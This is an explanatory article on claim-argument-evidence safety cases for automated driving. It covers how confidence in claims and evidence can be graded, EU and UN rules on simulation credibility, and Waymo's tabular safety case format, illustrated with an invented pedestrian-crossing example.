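# Graded confidence in claim-argument-evidence safety cases for automated driving

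## What are claims, arguments and evidence in a safety case for automated driving?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Engineers in the nuclear, defence and medical sectors have written safety cases for years, and ISO 26262, the car industry's standard on faults in vehicle electronics, also requires one. MISRA, a consortium that publishes guidance on automotive software and safety, issued guidelines for safety cases under ISO 26262 in 2019. Its later work, including *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024), covers vehicles with high and full driving automation, which do not rely on a human to take over. Such a vehicle has an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that, when engaged, perform the whole driving task without a human driver.

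In the claim-argument-evidence (CAE) format, the developer starts from one broad claim about the vehicle and breaks it into smaller claims, until each is narrow enough for a test, an analysis or a set of records to support it. An assessor can then grade how well the evidence supports each claim, using a word, a score, a probability or a set of belief values. What a grade means depends on what the developer has claimed and why the evidence should count in favour of that claim.

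### Why automated driving needs an argument

Vehicle regulation has traditionally relied on tests with a pass mark. A brake test, for example, measures a stopping distance that an inspector can compare with a limit. Driving as a whole is hard to test this way because the operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which an ADS is designed to drive, is so large. If a tester describes a street scene by only ten features, such as the light, the rain and the number of parked cars, and allows each feature five settings, there are already 5^10 combinations, almost ten million. That count leaves out the path and speed of every pedestrian, which vary continuously.

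The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents the manufacturers of most vehicles sold in the United States, raised this difficulty in its comments on the draft United Nations rules for automated driving. The draft required manufacturers to deal with "reasonably foreseeable" situations but gave no guidance on how many scenarios suffice. In the Alliance's view, this creates "an infinite test space". With better guidance, a manufacturer could know when to stop testing, but its tests would still not be exhaustive. Somebody would still have to explain why results from the tested scenarios are evidence about the untested ones.

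Legal requirements differ in how much explanation they call for. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) takes its examples from UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping. The permitted following distance is a specific requirement, and a manufacturer can show compliance with a table of all the tests it performed. Other requirements are general and have no strict metric or reference value. For those, the manufacturer has to show how the system responds in the relevant scenarios and give a convincing argument supported by quantified evidence.

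The top-level requirement is the most general. It is usually the "absence of unreasonable risk", because nobody can promise that a vehicle will never hurt anyone. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the UN draft, describes the safety case as how a manufacturer shows that the remaining risk is below the threshold of unreasonable risk. "Unreasonable risk" is also part of the statutory definition of motor vehicle safety in the United States, as the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026) pointed out in its comments on the draft. The standard doesn't specify a number, so a developer has to propose a number or some other measure and defend it.

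In *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) say that a safety case for a road vehicle should, at a minimum, describe the system and its environment and state how much trust the system needs. It should also address whether the system deserves that trust at first deployment, and whether it will continue to deserve it as the environment, the threats and the failures change.

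### The parts of the format

*Safety Justification Frameworks*, a 2012 paper by Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues on control systems for nuclear plants, defines a claim as an assertion "put forward for general acceptance", typically that a system or some part of it has a certain property. A claim has to be a statement that could be true or false, such as "the vehicle stops before the crossing line whenever a pedestrian is on the crossing", rather than a topic such as "emergency braking". A sub-claim is a claim that supports a larger one.

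Evidence is the material at the bottom of the structure, such as test reports, design analyses, source-code checks and records of earlier operation. Bishop and colleagues also count sub-claims and assumptions as evidence, but for grading it helps to keep these separate. An assumption is a statement accepted as true in the case without support, such as "the speed limit in the district will stay at 30 km/h". An assessor can examine a test report and judge how strong it is, but an assumption comes with no material to examine, so the assessor can only judge whether it is reasonable to make.

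The argument states why the evidence, or the set of sub-claims, is enough to establish the claim above. People new to the format tend to neglect it, since a diagram of boxes can look complete when nobody has written down why the lower boxes add up to the upper one. Bishop and colleagues list several accepted ways to split a claim:

- by architecture, with one sub-claim for each component and for the connections between components;
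- by function, with a system-level function divided into smaller functions;
- by attribute, so that a claim about behaviour becomes claims about timeliness, accuracy and robustness;
- by enumeration, where the developer lists the relevant items (all identified hazards, say) and answers each with evidence.

The argument has to justify whichever split the developer chooses. Bishop and colleagues give the example of a control system that must guarantee some condition in a nuclear plant. They split the top claim into two subclaims, that the specification is adequate to guarantee the condition and that the software implements the specification correctly. Software that meets the second subclaim can still fail to guarantee the condition, because it inherits any error in the specification. According to Bishop and colleagues, operating experience with highly reliable computer systems shows that specification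 errors are a significant cause of failure.

They also distinguish between kinds of support. Compliance with a standard is rule-based support. It gives an assessor more reason to trust the rest of the evidence, for instance that the testers ran the tests properly and on the right version of the software. But it does not directly show that the system behaves well, so a car maker that shows only its certificates has not shown that the car stops for people. Goal-based support addresses the behaviour itself. Risk-informed support comes from looking for hazards and for negative evidence that could overturn a claim.

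The format has its roots in philosophy. In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), the British philosopher Stephen Toulmin objected that formal logic poorly describes how people in courts or laboratories defend what they assert. In his model, a person makes a claim and points to data that support it. A warrant justifies the step from data to claim, and backing supports the warrant. In Toulmin's stock example, Harry was born in Bermuda (the data) and people born in Bermuda are generally British subjects (the warrant), so Harry is presumably a British subject (the claim), unless, for example, both his parents were aliens (the rebuttal).

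Adelard, a London safety consultancy, set out the engineering version in its *Safety Case Development Manual* of 1998. Toulmin's data became evidence and his warrant became the argument. EU-funded research projects developed the approach, and Bishop and colleagues report that the British nuclear industry had widely accepted it by 2012. Toulmin also included a qualifier, such as "presumably" in the example about Harry, to express how strongly the data and the warrant support the claim. The qualifier has no counterpart among the three elements that give CAE its name, but a confidence grade serves the same purpose for a claim in a safety case.

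### An invented example: yielding at crossings

The following safety case is invented and far smaller than a real one. Its top claim is that the vehicle yields to pedestrians at crossings well enough for driverless service in one district. Three sub-claims support this claim.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | An assumption behind it |
|---|---|---|
| C1: The vehicle passes the crossing scenarios. | Simulation and closed-course tests | The simulator reproduces the vehicle's sensors and brakes faithfully. |
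| C2: The scenarios represent the district's crossings. | Recorded road data | The crossings, and the people who use them, will not change much after the recording. |
| C3: Sensor and brake faults lead to a safe stop. | Fault injection, in which engineers cause faults on purpose | The injected faults include the ones that will matter in service. |

The argument has two parts, because at any moment the vehicle is either working as designed or faulty. If the vehicle yields in all the scenarios, and the scenarios fairly represent the district, then it will yield in the district when it is working as designed. If a faulty vehicle comes to a safe stop, it will not drive into anyone on a crossing.

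C1 and C2 are of little use without each other. Suppose the road recordings come only from weekday mornings, but on Saturday nights people leave the district's bars and step out between parked vans. The vehicle could pass every scenario in the set and still hit someone on a Saturday night. C1 would be true, with excellent evidence, but C2 would be weak, and more testing on the same scenarios would not fix it.

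A reviewer could also accept all three sub-claims and still reject the top claim. A police officer may wave pedestrians across against the lights, a situation that the scenario set leaves out because it rarely appears in the recordings. A vehicle that stops safely after a brake fault may come to rest on the crossing and force people to walk out into traffic. An attacker may interfere with the software, which is neither normal operation nor a fault of the kind the engineers injected. These objections concern the step from the sub-claims to the top claim, not the evidence for C1, C2 and C3, so an assessor has to judge that step separately.

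Developers can replace an assumption with a claim supported by evidence. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend that developers establish confidence in the simulation environment, both in its model of the tested system's behaviour and in the software that runs it. In the crossing case, the developer could replace the assumption under C1 with a further sub-claim that the simulator's predictions match what happens on the closed course, and support it by running the same scenarios in both. This makes the case longer, but the assessor has one less assumption to accept without evidence.

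### The risk in a claim and the confidence that it is true

"Well enough" is too vague to test. Suppose the developer of the invented vehicle instead claims that it fails to yield in fewer than one in a million encounters with a pedestrian at a crossing. The claim now specifies a limit on risk. "Confidence" is separate from that risk and here means how far the evidence justifies believing the claim.

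Assume that encounters are independent and that each has the same chance of failure. If that chance were exactly the limit r, the probability of n encounters in a row without a failure would be (1 − r)^n, which is very close to e^(−rn). A tester who has seen n encounters without a failure can therefore rule out a failure rate of r or more with a statistical confidence of 1 − e^(−rn). If r is one in a million, 300,000 encounters without a failure give a confidence of about 26 per cent, a million give 63 per cent, and about three million give 95 per cent.

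If the developer relaxes the limit to ten failures per million, the original 300,000 encounters support this weaker claim with 95 per cent confidence. The vehicle and the data are the same, and only the claim has changed. A reader therefore cannot judge safety from a grade of "95 per cent" or "high" without knowing which claim it belongs to. Confidence can also be very high when the result is bad. If a vehicle fails once in every hundred encounters, testing will soon show with very high confidence that it fails often.

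The calculation assumes that the tested encounters resemble those in the district (C2) and that the testers recorded every failure, so the 95 per cent does not account for doubt about either. The figure describes how often a test of this kind would mislead if the true rate were at the limit, not the probability that the claim is true.

The literature sometimes blurs the distinction between a claim and confidence in it. Bishop and colleagues write that claims are typically statements that "we are adequately confident" that a system has a property, which puts the confidence inside the claim. Later in the same paper they separate the two, saying that after review and challenge a team may modify the claim, adjust its confidence in the claim, or do both. The second usage is more practical. If a reviewer finds that the recordings contain no Saturday nights, the developer of the crossing case can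 narrow the claim to daytime service and keep its grade, or keep the claim and accept a lower grade. The narrower claim would no longer cover people who cross the road on a Saturday night.

### What the standards and the UN regulation require

UL 4600 is a standard for autonomous products, published by the American standards body Underwriters Laboratories in 2020 and revised since. It requires a safety case made of claims, argument and evidence, and much of its text lists topics that the case must address or give a reason for omitting. It also requires independent assessment and safety performance indicators. These indicators are measurements with thresholds, tied to claims, and can count against those claims once vehicles are in service. A developer may write the case in CAE, the graphical Goal Structuring Notation or structured prose. The standard sets no pass mark for the vehicle's performance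 and no scale for confidence.

ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2 applies to assurance cases for any system, and a safety case is an assurance case about safety. The standard requires a top-level claim, systematic argumentation, and the evidence and explicit assumptions that underlie the argumentation. It specifies that these parts must exist and how they fit together, but not how good they must be or which notation to use. The crossing case could conform with recordings from a single morning if its structure was in order, so conformity does not replace a grade.

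The newest requirements come from rules that the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body in Geneva, adopted on 24 June 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls them the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) explains that there were two votes on identical sets of rules because two treaties with overlapping membership govern vehicle standards. Under the 1958 agreement, countries accept one another's approvals. The United States, China and Canada belong only to the 1998 agreement, which does not provide for mutual recognition.

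Neither vote put the rules into force at once. According to the depositary notice that the United Nations (2026) circulated on 30 July, draft Regulation No. 185, the text under the 1958 agreement, will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the parties object within six months, by the end of January 2027. Under the 1998 agreement, each country decides through its own procedures what to adopt. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), in which the American road safety regulator invited views on the draft, describes that process.

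The safety case is central to both texts. In March 2026, Japan's representative told the World Forum that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, as the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), manufacturers must show, through claims, arguments and supporting evidence, that the ADS is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. A type approval authority or designated assessor then reviews the case.

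Both Consumer Reports and the Alliance objected that this comparison with a human driver lacks objective criteria, but they disagreed about who should check the result. Consumer Reports wanted independent assessment, and warned that without it a safety case could become a "documentation exercise" in which the manufacturer alone decides whether its vehicle is safe enough. In the same consultation, the Alliance said that no jurisdiction has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth proposed in the draft, and asked that a manufacturer's own staff be allowed to act as independent reviewers if they are organisationally separate. The Alliance has an obvious interest in lighter review, but its point about capacity deserves weight, because an authority without the expertise to question C2 would have to accept whatever grade the manufacturer gave it.

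The UN rules require documentation and also specify some of its structure. The Alliance's comments show that the draft had a section specifying claims, arguments and evidence. The Alliance objected that manufacturers who organise their safety work differently would have to refit it to this scheme. It also objected to the volume of documentation and the independent review, but did not mention a compulsory graphical notation or a confidence scale. The draft probably required neither, since the Alliance was alert to prescriptive detail and would probably have objected. This evidence is indirect, and the adopted text may differ from the draft.

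The guidance that accompanies the rules takes a similar approach. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a version submitted to the World Forum in November 2026 covers the structure of the safety case. An earlier proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would have the guidance state that its examples are not compulsory and that each safety case must fit its system and be assessed on its own merits. This leaves developers to work out their own ways of judging how well claims are supported, as the robotaxi company Waymo has done in *Assessing a Safety Case* (2026).

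## What does a confidence grade mean, and how is one given to a piece of evidence?

One assessor may write "high" beside a simulation report on the invented vehicle to mean that the vehicle very probably yields at crossings. Another may write it because experienced engineers ran the simulation on the right version of the software. Both judgements may be right, but a reader who sees only the word cannot tell which one the assessor made.

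### What a grade can measure

A grade can be the probability, written P(C | E), that a claim C is true given the evidence E and whatever else the assessor knows. This probability is subjective, meaning that it measures the assessor's degree of belief.

A grade can instead measure the strength of support, or how much the evidence changes belief in the claim. Most people believe before any test that a new car can stop on a dry road. If the car passes a careless test, the claim is still very probable, but the test has hardly changed its probability.

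Other grades describe the quality of the evidence itself: its relevance to the claim, how much of the operational design domain it covers, its provenance, the tools used to make it and the competence of the people who made it. Good quality does not guarantee strong support. An impeccable record of 10,000 kilometres on motorways gives almost no support to a claim about pedestrian crossings. A shaky video from an unknown witness has poor provenance, but if it is genuine and shows the vehicle driving through an occupied crossing, it counts heavily against the claim.

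A grade alone does not show how the assessor arrived at it. Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025) point out in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic* that two assessors can both give a numerical grade of 0.9, one based on years of data and the other on a guess. A grade is therefore of little use unless the assessor also records what it measures and the reasons for it.

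### Words, scores and probabilities

Many grades used in practice are rough. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) lists "gut feel" and ratings from 0 to 10 among the measures practitioners have used. Waymo also uses scores. The choice of scale limits what an assessor can calculate from the grades.

| Scale | Example | Permitted arithmetic | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
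| Ordered words | low, medium, high | Ranking, counting, finding the lowest, highest or middle grade | Turning the words into 1, 2, 3 and averaging them |
| Scores | 0 to 10, or −2 to +2 | The same as for words, unless each step has a defined and equal meaning | Treating the step from 2 to 3 as equal to the step from 8 to 9 |
| Probabilities | 0.95 | Addition and multiplication, under the rules of probability | Multiplying as if the claims were independent when they are not |

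Averaging ordered grades is unreliable because the result depends on arbitrarily chosen numbers. Suppose a developer has two test reports from one supplier, both graded "medium", and two from another, graded "low" and "high". Scoring low, medium and high as 1, 2 and 3 gives both suppliers an average of 2. Scoring them as 1, 2 and 4 puts the second supplier ahead, 2.5 to 2, and scoring them as 1, 3 and 4 puts the first ahead, 3 to 2.5. All three scales keep the grades in order, and the evidence gives no reason to prefer one of them.

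Averaging grades can also hide a failed claim. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) discusses a method by Yamamoto that grades claims from −2 ("strongly unsatisfied") through 0 ("unknown") to +2 ("strongly satisfied") and takes weighted averages. If C1 in the crossing case scored +2 and C2 scored −2, equal weights would give the parent claim a 0, or "unknown", although the assessor knows that the scenarios do not represent the district. Bloomfield and Rushby also take weighted averages for some splits of a claim, but they average probabilities, and they object that Yamamoto gives no justification for averaging scores.

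People can interpret the same words differently. Bloomfield and Rushby borrow an example from the statistician David Spiegelhalter, in which decision makers interpreted "fair chance" in different ways before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, and this contributed to the failure. They also give an example in which relying on numbers was the problem. Before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, engineers had serious concerns about how its seals would behave in the cold, while managers relied on numerical risk estimates that understated the danger.

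One compromise is to give each word a fixed probability. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) suggests 1.0 for "certain", 0.99 for "very confident", 0.9 for "confident", 0.5 for "neutral", 0.1 for "surprised" (if the statement turned out to be true) and 0.01 for "very surprised". This makes calculation possible, provided that assessors use each word to mean its assigned probability. Moving from "confident" to "very confident" cuts the doubt from one in ten to one in a hundred, so an assessor who picks the stronger word out of enthusiasm may understate the doubt tenfold.

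### Confirmation measures

Evidence is strong when it is much likelier if the claim is true than if the claim is false. Bloomfield and Rushby take this idea from confirmation theory, the branch of philosophy that studies how evidence supports hypotheses, and they use it in Assurance 2.0, their stricter form of CAE. One of their preferred measures comes from the mathematician I. J. Good, who developed it with Alan Turing while breaking codes in the Second World War:

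Good(C, E) = log [ P(E | C) / P(E | ¬C) ]

Here ¬C means that the claim is false. Another measure, from the economist John Maynard Keynes, compares the probability of the claim after the evidence with its prior probability P(C), the probability before the evidence:

Keynes(C, E) = log [ P(C | E) / P(C) ]

The logarithm puts irrelevant evidence at zero, supporting evidence above zero and counter-evidence below it. Good's measure is the logarithm of P(E | C) / P(E | ¬C). By Bayes' rule, this ratio is the factor by which the evidence multiplies the claim's odds (the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false).

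An invented example shows what the measures add. Simulators A and B each pass a safe vehicle with probability 0.95, but A passes an unsafe vehicle with probability 0.2 and B with probability 0.7. If 100 safe and 100 unsafe vehicles are tested, the prior probability that a vehicle is safe is 0.5. A would pass 95 safe and 20 unsafe vehicles, so the probability that a vehicle with a pass is safe is 95/115, or about 0.83. B would pass 95 safe and 70 unsafe vehicles, which gives 95/165, or about 0.58.

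| | Simulator A | Simulator B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that a safe vehicle passes | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Probability that an unsafe vehicle passes | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Good's measure (logarithm to base 10) | 0.68 | 0.13 |
| Posterior from a prior of 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| Keynes's measure from a prior of 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Posterior from a prior of 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Keynes's measure from a prior of 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

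A supplier could truthfully advertise either simulator as one that 95 per cent of safe vehicles pass. Only the pass rate for unsafe vehicles shows which simulator's pass is stronger evidence of safety. The posterior can also mislead, because it includes the confidence an assessor had before the test. An optimist who starts at 0.9 ends at 0.92 after a pass from simulator B, which is higher than the 0.83 that a neutral assessor reaches after a pass from the much better simulator.

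The measures sometimes rank evidence differently. Keynes's measure gives simulator B 0.06 with the neutral assessor's prior and simulator A only 0.04 with the optimist's, while Good's measure scores A far higher than B whatever the prior. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge such differences but expect the measures to agree when evidence is strong, and they see value in having assessors answer differently worded questions. Good's formula, for example, requires an assessor to consider how the evidence could have arisen if the claim were false.

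The maximum value on Keynes's scale depends on the prior. In the 2024 paper, Bloomfield and Rushby consider an expert who moves from "neutral" (0.5) to "confident" (0.9). They calculate a value of 0.26 and call it "rather lukewarm", but complete certainty would have given only log 2, or 0.30. On Good's measure the same change scores 0.95, because the odds have risen ninefold. A threshold for acceptable evidence therefore makes sense only for a specific measure and, if that measure is Keynes's, a specific prior.

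Developers rarely know figures like 0.2 and 0.7. They could estimate them by planting known defects in copies of the driving software and counting how many defective copies the simulator passes. The estimate would be good only to the extent that the planted defects resemble the unknown ones. For most evidence, an assessor has to rely on judgement. Bloomfield and Rushby argued in *Assurance 2.0* (2020) that rough answers such as "low" and "high" are usually enough.

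Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a test oracle, which decides whether a test has passed. The developer offers evidence that the oracle worked well on the previous version of a system. A reviewer asks whether the requirements have changed since then, and the developer says they have, a little. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the evidence has no value, because it doesn't show whether the oracle works for the changed requirements. They are right if any fault in the oracle must lie in the changed part. But if the oracle could also have been faulty from the start, its good record rules out some possible faults, and the evidence deserves a little credit. In either case, asking about the counterclaim exposed a gap that a grade of "high" would have hidden.

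The same reasoning explains why varied evidence is better than more of the same. In the 2024 paper, the boost from a second piece of evidence E2, after a first piece E1, is

P(C | E2 and E1) / P(C | E1) = P(E2 | C and E1) / P(E2 | E1)

The boost is large when E2 is unlikely given E1 alone but likely if the claim is also true. If simulator A always returns the same result for the same vehicle and scenarios, a second run is certain to repeat the first pass, so both sides of the equation equal one and the posterior stays at 0.83. If the developer instead runs a closed-course test that has the same error rates as simulator A but makes its errors independently, a pass raises the posterior to about 0.96.

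Sceptics doubt that people can make such judgements. In a well-known experiment, subjects read about Linda, a politically active philosophy graduate, and most rated "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "bank teller", although a conjunction can't be more probable than one of its parts. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer a later interpretation, in which subjects judged how well the description supported each statement rather than how probable the statement was. If so, people weigh evidence fairly naturally, but an assessor asked for a probability may give a measure of support instead.

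### From what was measured to what it shows

Bloomfield and Rushby separate a claim about "something measured", such as "the vehicle passed all the crossing scenarios in simulator A", from a claim about "something useful", such as "the vehicle yields at crossings in the district". A test report establishes the measured claim almost by itself. Inferring the useful claim from the measured one also requires a reason, such as a theory of why these scenarios and this simulator predict behaviour on the street. An assessor should apply a confirmation measure to the useful claim rather than the measured one.

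A wartime survey of American bombers shows how the step can fail. The survey covered only aircraft that had returned, which had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines. Armouring the fuselage because it had more holes would have been a mistake, since these aircraft had survived their damage. The statistician Abraham Wald advised armouring the parts with fewer holes instead. The road recordings behind C2 could mislead in a similar way. They show people who crossed, but not people who stayed on the kerb because the traffic frightened them and who may step out once they learn that driverless cars always stop.

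Evidence can also raise the probability of a claim that joins two statements without supporting both of them. For example, learning that a playing card is an ace raises the probability that it is the ace of hearts from 1/52 to 1/4. The ace of hearts is red, but the probability that the card is red is still 1/2. Similarly, daytime tests can raise the probability that a vehicle yields both by day and at night without supporting the claim that it yields at night. Bloomfield and Rushby address this by requiring support for each part of a joint claim.

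Bloomfield and Rushby's 2025 report uses two kinds of grade in sequence. Assessors first use a confirmation measure to decide whether the evidence discriminates well enough to accept. They then carry forward a second grade, which is the posterior probability of the useful claim given the measured one, multiplied by their confidence in any condition on which the step depends. If simulator A's pass gives a posterior probability of 0.83 and the assessor is 98 per cent confident that the simulator ran the same software as the vehicle, the grade is about 0.81. This method requires numbers, which Bloomfield and Rushby had mostly advised against in 2020. The revised version, *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2026), still recommends numbers only as an additional tool alongside logical and critical review.

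### Grading evidence by its attributes

It is hard to estimate how probable a particular design review or list of hazards would be if the vehicle were unsafe, but easier to ask who wrote it and whether anyone checked it. *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Assessing Confidence in Safety Evidence* (Nair, Walkinshaw and colleagues, 2014) builds a grading method from such questions. Their topics came from interviews with safety experts and from 16 checklists used in aerospace, avionics, railways and defence.

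The method divides confidence in a piece of evidence into trustworthiness and appropriateness. Trustworthiness covers the people who made the evidence, their processes and tools, whether the document follows the expected form, and past use of similar evidence. Appropriateness covers whether this type of evidence can support the claim and whether this particular item does. Each attribute has a weight. The assessor answers questions about each attribute on a five-point scale and states how confident they are in each answer.

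In the worked example, an assessor grades a hazard log, the record of the hazards that engineers have identified. The assessor answers two questions about the independence of the people who checked it: "yes" (4 on the scale) with 80 per cent confidence, and "absolutely" (5) with full confidence. Evidential reasoning, the algorithm that combines the answers, keeps a separate share of belief for each point on the scale, plus a share for doubt, instead of averaging the scores. With equal weights, the shares for independence are 0.364 for the fourth point, 0.545 for the fifth and 0.091 for doubt. Including two less favourable answers about competence lowers the overall result to 0.099 for "medium", 0.452 for "high" and 0.281 for "very high", with 0.168 for doubt.

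Nair and colleagues then reduce this distribution to a single word, but they choose it incorrectly. They report "medium" confidence in the hazard log because 0.099, the share for "medium", is the median of the five shares of belief (0, 0, 0.099, 0.452 and 0.281). The median grade is the point on the scale with half of the belief on either side, which is "high" whether all the doubt is assigned to the bottom of the scale or to the top. They also give the assessor's confidence in the assessment as 9.9 per cent, or "very low". By their own definition it should be the sum of the shares, 83.2 per cent, which they class as "very high". The distribution itself is sound, but a manager who reads only the two summary words would get a much more negative picture than the assessor's answers justify.

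Weights cause a different problem, because strong attributes can make up for a fatally weak one. In the paper's illustrative weights, tools count for a fifth of trustworthiness, which counts for half of the total. If an assessor were certain that the tools deserved "very low" and everything else "very high", the algorithm would assign about 96 per cent of the belief to "very high". This would be absurd for a simulator that models the brakes wrongly, since that error can make every result useless.

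In the evaluation, nine practitioners saw a presentation and a video of the software and answered a questionnaire. Six agreed that the method would lead to more accurate assessments, but the evaluation did not examine whether the grades were accurate.

Hafver and colleagues avoid the problem that weights create by requiring every criterion to hold. An assessor may treat a claim as true or false only if the evidence points consistently in one direction after a search for counter-evidence, its interpretation is uncontroversial, its source is trustworthy and free of conflicts of interest, and the people who produced it applied a recognised method correctly. Independent checks can make up for a doubtful source or a new method. Otherwise the claim is "uncertain", unless the developer can control it well enough to treat it as an assumption. The resulting scale is very coarse, because a claim that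 narrowly misses one criterion gets the same grade as a claim with no evidence. Hafver and colleagues have not yet tested the approach on a real case.

*A Methodology for Automating Assurance Case Generation* (Ramakrishna, Hartsell and colleagues, 2020) also uses attribute grades, in an argument that an emergency braking system keeps a small automated vehicle from hitting the car in front. The vehicle, DeepNNCar, is a remote-control car with a camera and a LIDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. An expert scored the evidence about the LIDAR as follows, and the scores were combined by evidential reasoning, using weights that the expert chose by intuition.

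| Attribute of the LIDAR evidence | Scores |
|---|---|
| Precision at 0–3 m, 3–6 m and 6–12 m | 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 |
| Precision at 2 and 4 scans per second | 0.4, 0.6 |
| Programming language | Python 0.5, C++ 0.8 |
| Developers' software knowledge | programming 0.4, communication protocols 0.7 |
| Developers' hardware knowledge | 0.6 to 0.8, depending on the subject |

A score of 0.8 stands for good precision at short range in one row of the table, a preference for C++ in another and a developer's knowledge of motor signals in a third. None of these is the probability that a claim is true. Combining scores, for example into one overall score for the LIDAR, also hides the most useful information in the table, which is how performance varies with distance. The LIDAR measures well at two metres and less well at ten, so the same test results support a claim about braking behind a close car better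 than a claim about spotting a distant one.

When several pieces of evidence could support a claim, Ramakrishna and colleagues select the one with the highest score. Most components in their example had only one piece of evidence, so the rule had little effect. In a larger case, it could lead a developer to choose the most favourable report over a less polished one that contradicts it.

Attributes of evidence, such as the tester's independence, are more useful as reasons for a probability than as a replacement for one. A tester whose bonus depends on the launch date is more likely to pass an unsafe vehicle, so a lack of independence raises P(E | ¬C) and lowers Good's measure. An assessor who reasons this way has to explain how a weakness could have produced a false pass. If it could easily have done so, it will lower the grade a great deal, whatever its weight on a checklist.

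### Credibility of simulation in EU and UN rules

Much of the evidence for an ADS comes from simulation, so regulators have written rules for deciding whether to trust the simulators. The European Union's rules are in Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles. That regulation is still in force, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended it in March 2026 to add requirements for automated valet parking, as ERTICO's *New EU rules for automated valet parking* describes.

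The EU rules name five properties of a credible simulation: what it can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, whether its data and algorithms are correct, what training its users need, and whether it suits the vehicle and its operational design domain. Assessors judge these through five factors:

- management of the simulation and its software versions;
- the team's experience and expertise;
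- the description of the models, with their assumptions and limits;
- the origin and quality of the input data;
- verification, validation and the treatment of uncertainty.

Much of this resembles Nair and colleagues' attributes. The manufacturer has to keep every version of the toolchain that produced certification data, trace results to the version that produced them, and justify how far the simulation may deviate from reality for the test's purpose. The depth of the assessment depends on how seriously an error would affect human safety and how much the simulated results influence the ADS. Some tools need a full assessment, some need none, and the assessor decides for those in between.

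The regulation comes closest to grading where it treats a simulation as credible if the "obtained levels" of quality reach the "required levels". But the provisions on management, staff, data and model description set out duties and don't define levels, so two authorities could hold the same toolchain to different standards. The regulation is also unclear about who judges the team. The decision is based on the manufacturer's demonstration that it follows ISO 9001, a quality management standard, or something similar, yet the authority "may not substitute its judgment" with the manufacturer's. Read literally, this forbids the authority to defer to the manufacturer, but the drafters may have meant the opposite.

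UN rules use the same approach. UN Regulation No. 171, on driver control assistance systems, has an annex of principles for assessing the credibility of virtual toolchains. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (Cieslik, Expósito Jiménez and colleagues, 2023) reports that a UN working group had already described the available test platforms for automated driving, and how they interact, in a document on new assessment and test methods. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2024) records a July 2024 proposal to turn the UN's safety guidelines into credibility provisions for the new automated driving rules.

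Credibility assessment grades evidence in one sense, by judging the quality of the tool that produced it. Under the EU rules, the outcome defines the conditions in which the manufacturer may use the simulation. This is valuable because a toolchain validated only on dry roads should not support claims about ice. But the assessment does not establish how strongly a particular pass supports a particular claim. Even a simulator that reproduces sensors and brakes perfectly can pass an unsafe vehicle if the scenarios leave out Saturday nights in the district. Both simulators in the invented example might be credible in the regulatory sense, and the assessor would still need to know that one of them passes 70 per cent of unsafe vehicles.

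Euro NCAP, the European consumer programme that rates new cars, checks simulation results more directly. Under its *Supporting Protocol Safe Driving Crash Avoidance Virtual Testing* (2025), the manufacturer first compares its simulation with physical tests, using defined indicators and Euro NCAP's own scripts, and then predicts how the car will perform in a grid of test conditions. Euro NCAP physically tests randomly chosen cells of the grid. If the car failed five of 50 predicted passes checked this way, an assessor could estimate that about one predicted pass in ten is wrong. That estimate would apply to the conditions in the grid, so a developer using it for C2 would still have to show that the grid resembles the district's streets.

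## How does Waymo grade the claims and evidence in its safety case?

Waymo, a robotaxi company, applies the idea of credibility to its whole safety case, while regulators apply it to simulation tools. In *Building a Credible Case for Safety*, Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues (2023) described the format of the case and the qualities that make one credible. *Assessing a Safety Case*, by Scott Schnelle and five co-authors, added a scoring scheme. It was released in June 2025 and published in April 2026 through SAE International, an engineering association that writes vehicle standards.

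Waymo's case covers the driving software and the rest of its driverless ride-hailing service, including roadside and remote assistance. The top-level goal is the absence of unreasonable risk. Waymo divides this risk by the source of the hazard: the vehicle's architecture (e.g. a blind spot left by sensor placement), its driving behaviour (e.g. passing too close to a cyclist) and the running of the service (e.g. an intruder getting into a car).

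### A table in plain language

Waymo writes its arguments as tables and doesn't draw them as diagrams. Favarò and colleagues describe the template as an adaptation of the claim-argument-evidence format and of Toulmin's analysis. Each numbered entry has a cell for the context, the argument, the evidence, the limitations and the counter-arguments. An entry for sub-claim C2 of the invented crossing case might look like this:

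| Context | Argument | Evidence | Limitations | Counter-arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in one district | The scenarios represent the district's crossings, because engineers built them from recordings made at every crossing. | Link to the recordings and their analysis | All the recordings come from weekday mornings. | Engineers considered using national crash records, but rejected them because they omit encounters that ended without a crash. |

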